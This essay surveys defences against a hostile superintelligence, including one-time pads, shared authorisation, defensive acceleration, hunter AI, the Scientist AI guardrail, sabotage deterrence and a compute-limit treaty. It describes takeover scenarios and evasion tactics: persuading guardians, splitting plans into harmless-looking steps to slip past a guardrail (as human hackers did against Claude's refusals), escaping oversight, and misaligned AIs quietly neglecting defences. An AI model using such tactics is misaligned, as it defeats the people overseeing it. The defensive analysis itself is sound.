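A friendly superintelligence might arrive too late to stop a hostile one, or miss a critical attack, so a defense that didn't depend on it would be valuable. People could make their communications, software and buildings much harder to attack, use narrow AI to fight or restrain a dangerous AI, or prevent anyone from creating one.

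### Limits that also bind a superintelligence

No AI, however clever, can guess a long, random, secret number except by luck. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of a longer RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defenses on limits of this kind, which come from physics, information theory and the amount of computation that some problems require. They don't claim that any defense would be perfect, but they hypothesize that good safeguards would force a superintelligence to use more time, energy and computing power, and would make people more likely to notice an attack while they could still respond.

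In their example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, and Alice and Bob add protection to match. When AIvan can find the encryption keys on their computers, they move the keys offline. They shield their equipment with Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block radio signals that might leak information. They switch to post-quantum encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. A superintelligence might still find a quick method, since nobody has proved that none exists. By the end, AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad.

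A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that only the sender and receiver have. Suppose Alice wants to send STOP. She numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, then adds the next number from the pad to each letter of her message, going back to 0 after 25.

| | 1st letter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | O (14) | P (15) |
| Number from the pad | 7 | 11 | 20 | 3 |
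| What Alice sends | Z (25) | E (4) | I (8) | S (18) |

Bob subtracts the same numbers and reads STOP. AIvan sees only ZEIS. If the pad had been 20, 22, 17, 14, those letters would have meant FIRE, and each of the 456,976 possible four-letter combinations has a pad that would produce it from ZEIS. Every pad is equally likely, so AIvan learns only the length of the message, no matter how much it computes. This only works if the numbers are truly random and secret, there is one for each letter, and they are never reused.

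The pad protects a message only while it travels. AIvan could read the message through a camera in Bob's office, or cut the connection. If AIvan already knew the message was STOP, it could send MTLH instead, which Bob would decode as FIRE. Alice can guard against that with an authentication code, a check value that uses more secret random numbers. She and Bob would still need a safe way to share all the secret numbers beforehand. Secrecy is also only a small part of defense, which includes curing infections and keeping water systems running.

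AIvan could also try to talk someone into handing over the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion can fail and that each attempt risks discovery. They suggest requiring several people to authorize an action, or dividing a secret among them. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each guardian and needs all five, its chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If any three of the five are enough, its chance rises to about 6%, but the system keeps working when two guardians are away. Both figures assume that the guardians decide independently, but one convincing forged order from the president might fool all five.

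Many of these protections already fail against human attackers. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm got into computers with no internet connection at an Iranian nuclear plant and damaged its centrifuges. A Faraday cage doesn't help if an employee carries the data outside, and slowing a connection doesn't help much when the AI needs to send only a short instruction. Stuxnet shows how much these protections depend on the people and procedures around them, and a superintelligence would look for weaknesses there first. It doesn't refute the idea of building on physical limits, because it broke no law of physics.

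Upgrading all the important systems would also take years, and engineers would have to keep rechecking them as AI improved. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, most of the work would be unfinished. An AI might not have to defeat most of the defenses. If it killed 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, and threatened to continue, governments might surrender. To prevent that, governments would have to protect nuclear and chemical weapons, food, water and millions of self-driving cars, as well as their own messages.

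### Armor for the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster, which he calls "defensive acceleration". Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, give examples ranging from Starlink's satellite internet to new kinds of vaccine. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the idea to the scenario in *AI 2027*. In its darker ending, the AI silently infects nearly everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and kills most of the survivors with drones. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one side godlike technology while everyone else's defenses hardly improve.

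Against an airborne disease, he proposes cleaner indoor air, tests that detect infection within hours, and treatments that broadly strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 combined. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to one or fewer, so an outbreak could not grow. He also wants sensors that read the genetic sequences of unknown viruses in the environment, which would make a silent attack much harder.

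These factors assume that nearly everyone has the protection. If each measure covered only half of the contacts through which the disease spreads, the factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, for a combined reduction of about 2.9. A person with measles would still infect at least four others. Buterin expects installation to be faster than we are used to. He argues that if the strongest AI in this scenario can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps and filters in our buildings.

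He is also optimistic about software, because once excellent bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can run it before each release and fix the flaws before attackers see the code. To protect people against manipulation, he would give them AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable than the persuader.

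Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He doesn't promise people a complete victory, and his biological defenses, for instance, don't cover mosquito-sized drones. He also sets three conditions: the hostile AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to resist.

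Somebody has to build these defenses, and in the darker ending of *AI 2027* nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo (2025), a co-author of the scenario, argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that misaligned AIs could run many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. In the discussion that followed, Tom Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses, ask human experts for another 50, and look for good ideas the AI had left out. It could then train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant, because companies routinely ignore outside experts' favorite ideas without being part of a plot.

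They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo expects a friendly AI that is six months behind to lose. Davidson thinks six months might not matter much, since building the physical means for a takeover could take years. Each could be right about a different kind of attack, because a six-month lead matters much more in hacking than in construction.

Yudkowsky raised a more practical doubt in the same discussion, asking where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. His example is a good reason not to count on a defense just because someone could build it, though one missing product doesn't prove that defenses always come late.

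Buterin's plan still requires some AI that people can trust, but a somewhat weaker one might be enough if people had already installed the defenses. If people have time to prepare, that counts against the claim that only an equal could resist a hostile superintelligence.

### Hunting the wolves

Buterin prefers defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that hunt down every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could turn a central security system against the people it protects. Kokotajlo replies that we don't always have that choice, and gives the example that societies catch murderers because they can't give everybody body armor.

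Vermeer considers two kinds of program that would hunt a rogue AI after it had spread. The first is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Criminals already run similar programs on other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but the vermin's calculations would be deliberately useless. The vermin would have to break into computers and adapt quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would contain a kill switch to shut them down afterwards, although the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

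Vermin could be much less intelligent than a hostile superintelligence, just as rats don't need to outwit a farmer to eat his grain. But they would also slow down the hospitals and banks that shared the same computers. If they evolved until the superintelligence couldn't get rid of them, people probably couldn't either.

The second kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. In 2003, somebody tried a very simple version against the Blaster worm, which was spreading through Windows computers. Their worm, Welchia, entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. But it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was cleaning.

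A hunter poses a smaller version of the friendly guardian problem. It would need to defeat an adaptable enemy while remaining under human control or reliably aligned, and Vermeer suspects it may be impossible to do both. The hunter might need to be as independent as the rogue AI to win, but that independence could make it a second rogue AI.

Vermeer points out that the hunter could use whole data centers openly, while the rogue AI might have to find computing power on scattered devices. Suppose the hunter's restrictions make it a tenth as effective as the rogue AI would be with the same computing power, but the hunter has 100 times as much. If effectiveness grows in proportion to computing power, the hunter is still ten times as effective, but if it grows only with the square root of computing power, the two are equal. The hunter's advantage also shrinks if the rogue AI has taken over data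 centers.

### A guardrail without goals

An AI that never acts by itself might be a safer way to restrain one that does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Its developers would train it to understand the world, not to please people or achieve anything.

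As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause various harms, and block the action if the risk was above a limit people had set. The limit would have to be very strict for a busy agent. Suppose it allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm per action. An agent that took a million actions, each right at the limit, would cause about 100 serious harms. Keeping the chance of even one serious harm to about 1% would require a limit of 1 in 100 million, and the Scientist AI would have to estimate such tiny risks accurately.

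Answering questions can also change the world. A forecast that a candidate will win may affect how people vote, so an AI could in principle make its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect events. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution. This is a prediction from a research plan for a system they had not yet built.

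A capable agent would look for harmful actions that the guardrail would wrongly allow. It might split a plan into steps that each look harmless, as human hackers did to get around Claude's refusals. More fundamentally, a guardrail restrains only agents whose actions pass through it. An escaped AI will act without going through it, and a cult that wants a murderous AI won't install one.

Bengio and colleagues mainly want companies to build non-agentic AI instead of dangerous agents, and offer the guardrail AI as a precaution if companies build the agents anyway. The guardrail could also monitor the defenders' own hunter. Vermeer mentions this combination but fears the guardrail might make the hunter too weak to win.

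### Sabotage before the project finishes

Bombs and cyberattacks are much more useful against a superintelligence before it is finished. Its developers need large data centers, which are hard to hide, and no AI is yet capable of defending them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this, which they called "mutually assured AI malfunction". Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as an analogue of nuclear deterrence. Under this strategy, no state would make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

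One of the three RAND commentators later repeated two objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. First, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't believable. Second, neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

The second objection is serious even if the spies are good. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. An intelligence service would detect this 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where the rival was not close. When the alarm goes off, the chance that it is correct is

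(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

About two out of three attacks would be against a country that wasn't close.

Supporters can reply that a country could secretly corrupt the software for one important training run instead of destroying hundreds of sites. This might delay a rival by months, and would be less likely to start a war than bombing. But the rival could restart with better security, so the country might have to repeat the sabotage indefinitely. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the strategy "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold.

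Even a believable threat would deter only projects that looked like bids for dominance. A rival might ignore a modest commercial project that accidentally produced a misaligned AI.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should instead prepare to survive whatever happens, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This could make war between states less likely, because a country that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to start a war to prevent one. But both sides would keep building stronger AI, and either might lose control of it.

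### A treaty against building one

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose stopping the race to superintelligence through a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include nearly every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

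The treaty would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still build specialized AI for purposes such as self-driving cars.

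Inspectors would track AI chips to enforce the limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer used half of that capacity, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the banned level.

Limits based only on the number of training operations would gradually become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands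 of people have the skills for such research, which would make it easier for governments to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

Under the treaty, coalition members could still sabotage a violator's project if diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop it. The treaty's inspections should also give states much better information about each other's progress than spying alone, which partly answers RAND's second objection to the deterrence plan.

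The main difficulty is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Starting small seems sensible, but leaders who accept that the danger is real may still fear each other more than they fear AI.

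Others worry that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by letting them monitor computing centers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared international control. These could limit abuse where courts are independent, but would do much less elsewhere.

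One objection to relying on defensive technology is that some attacks may always be cheaper than the defenses against them. Even where defense eventually wins, attackers may be able to do enormous damage first. Buterin would agree with part of this. He wrote in 2025 that slowing down superintelligence was still good, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to do it. Some of the secure hardware he wants for defense could also help inspectors verify such a treaty.

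Scher and colleagues warned that a halt had to come before anyone trained a dangerous AI. After that, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", which suggests that it is already too late for a treaty that controls only training. Governments could still try to prevent superintelligence, but they would also need to secure the powerful models that companies already have.

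The restrictions would remain until, among other conditions, alignment research had a record of success over several years. The treaty would therefore postpone the point when people might need a friendly superintelligence to defeat a hostile one, but it offers no other way to defeat one. The delay would give people more time to learn how to build a friendly one or to decide that nobody should.

### What helps against people, and what has to start early

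These measures differ in how much they would help against human misuse and in whether anyone could still start them after a hostile AI had appeared.

| Measure | Effect on human misuse | Could it begin after a hostile AI exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure communications and shared authorization | Would stop some hackers and impostors | Partly, in places the AI has not reached |
| Safer software, cleaner air and early detection of disease | Would protect people whoever is attacking | Partly, but large-scale installation takes years |
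| Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI | Little, and criminals might copy them | Use could begin then, but development would probably have to start earlier |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Could block harmful actions where the operator installs it | Not for an agent that has already escaped |
| Threat of sabotage | Might deter a government seeking dominance | No, because it depends on stopping the project first |
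| Treaty | Would prevent misuse of stronger models, but leave existing ones in use | No, although it could prevent others |

Hardening has the broadest benefits, since fixing a flaw stops criminals as well as an escaped AI. The treaty would do little about today's fraud, because scammers could keep the chatbots they already use. A Scientist AI could even create a new opportunity for misuse, because a person with harmful aims could ask it about biology and supply the goals it lacks. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to withhold answers that would influence the world in unethical ways, but someone who stole the model could run it without the second copy.

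Even the measures that could begin late would work better with preparation. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it arrives. Players in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran similarly wanted quicker analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger essential services, and a detailed response plan, all ready in advance.

Preparations that are useful in ordinary years are easier to fund. Even a government that expects no superintelligence has a reason to improve the air in schools and hospitals, because doing so would also reduce the spread of flu.
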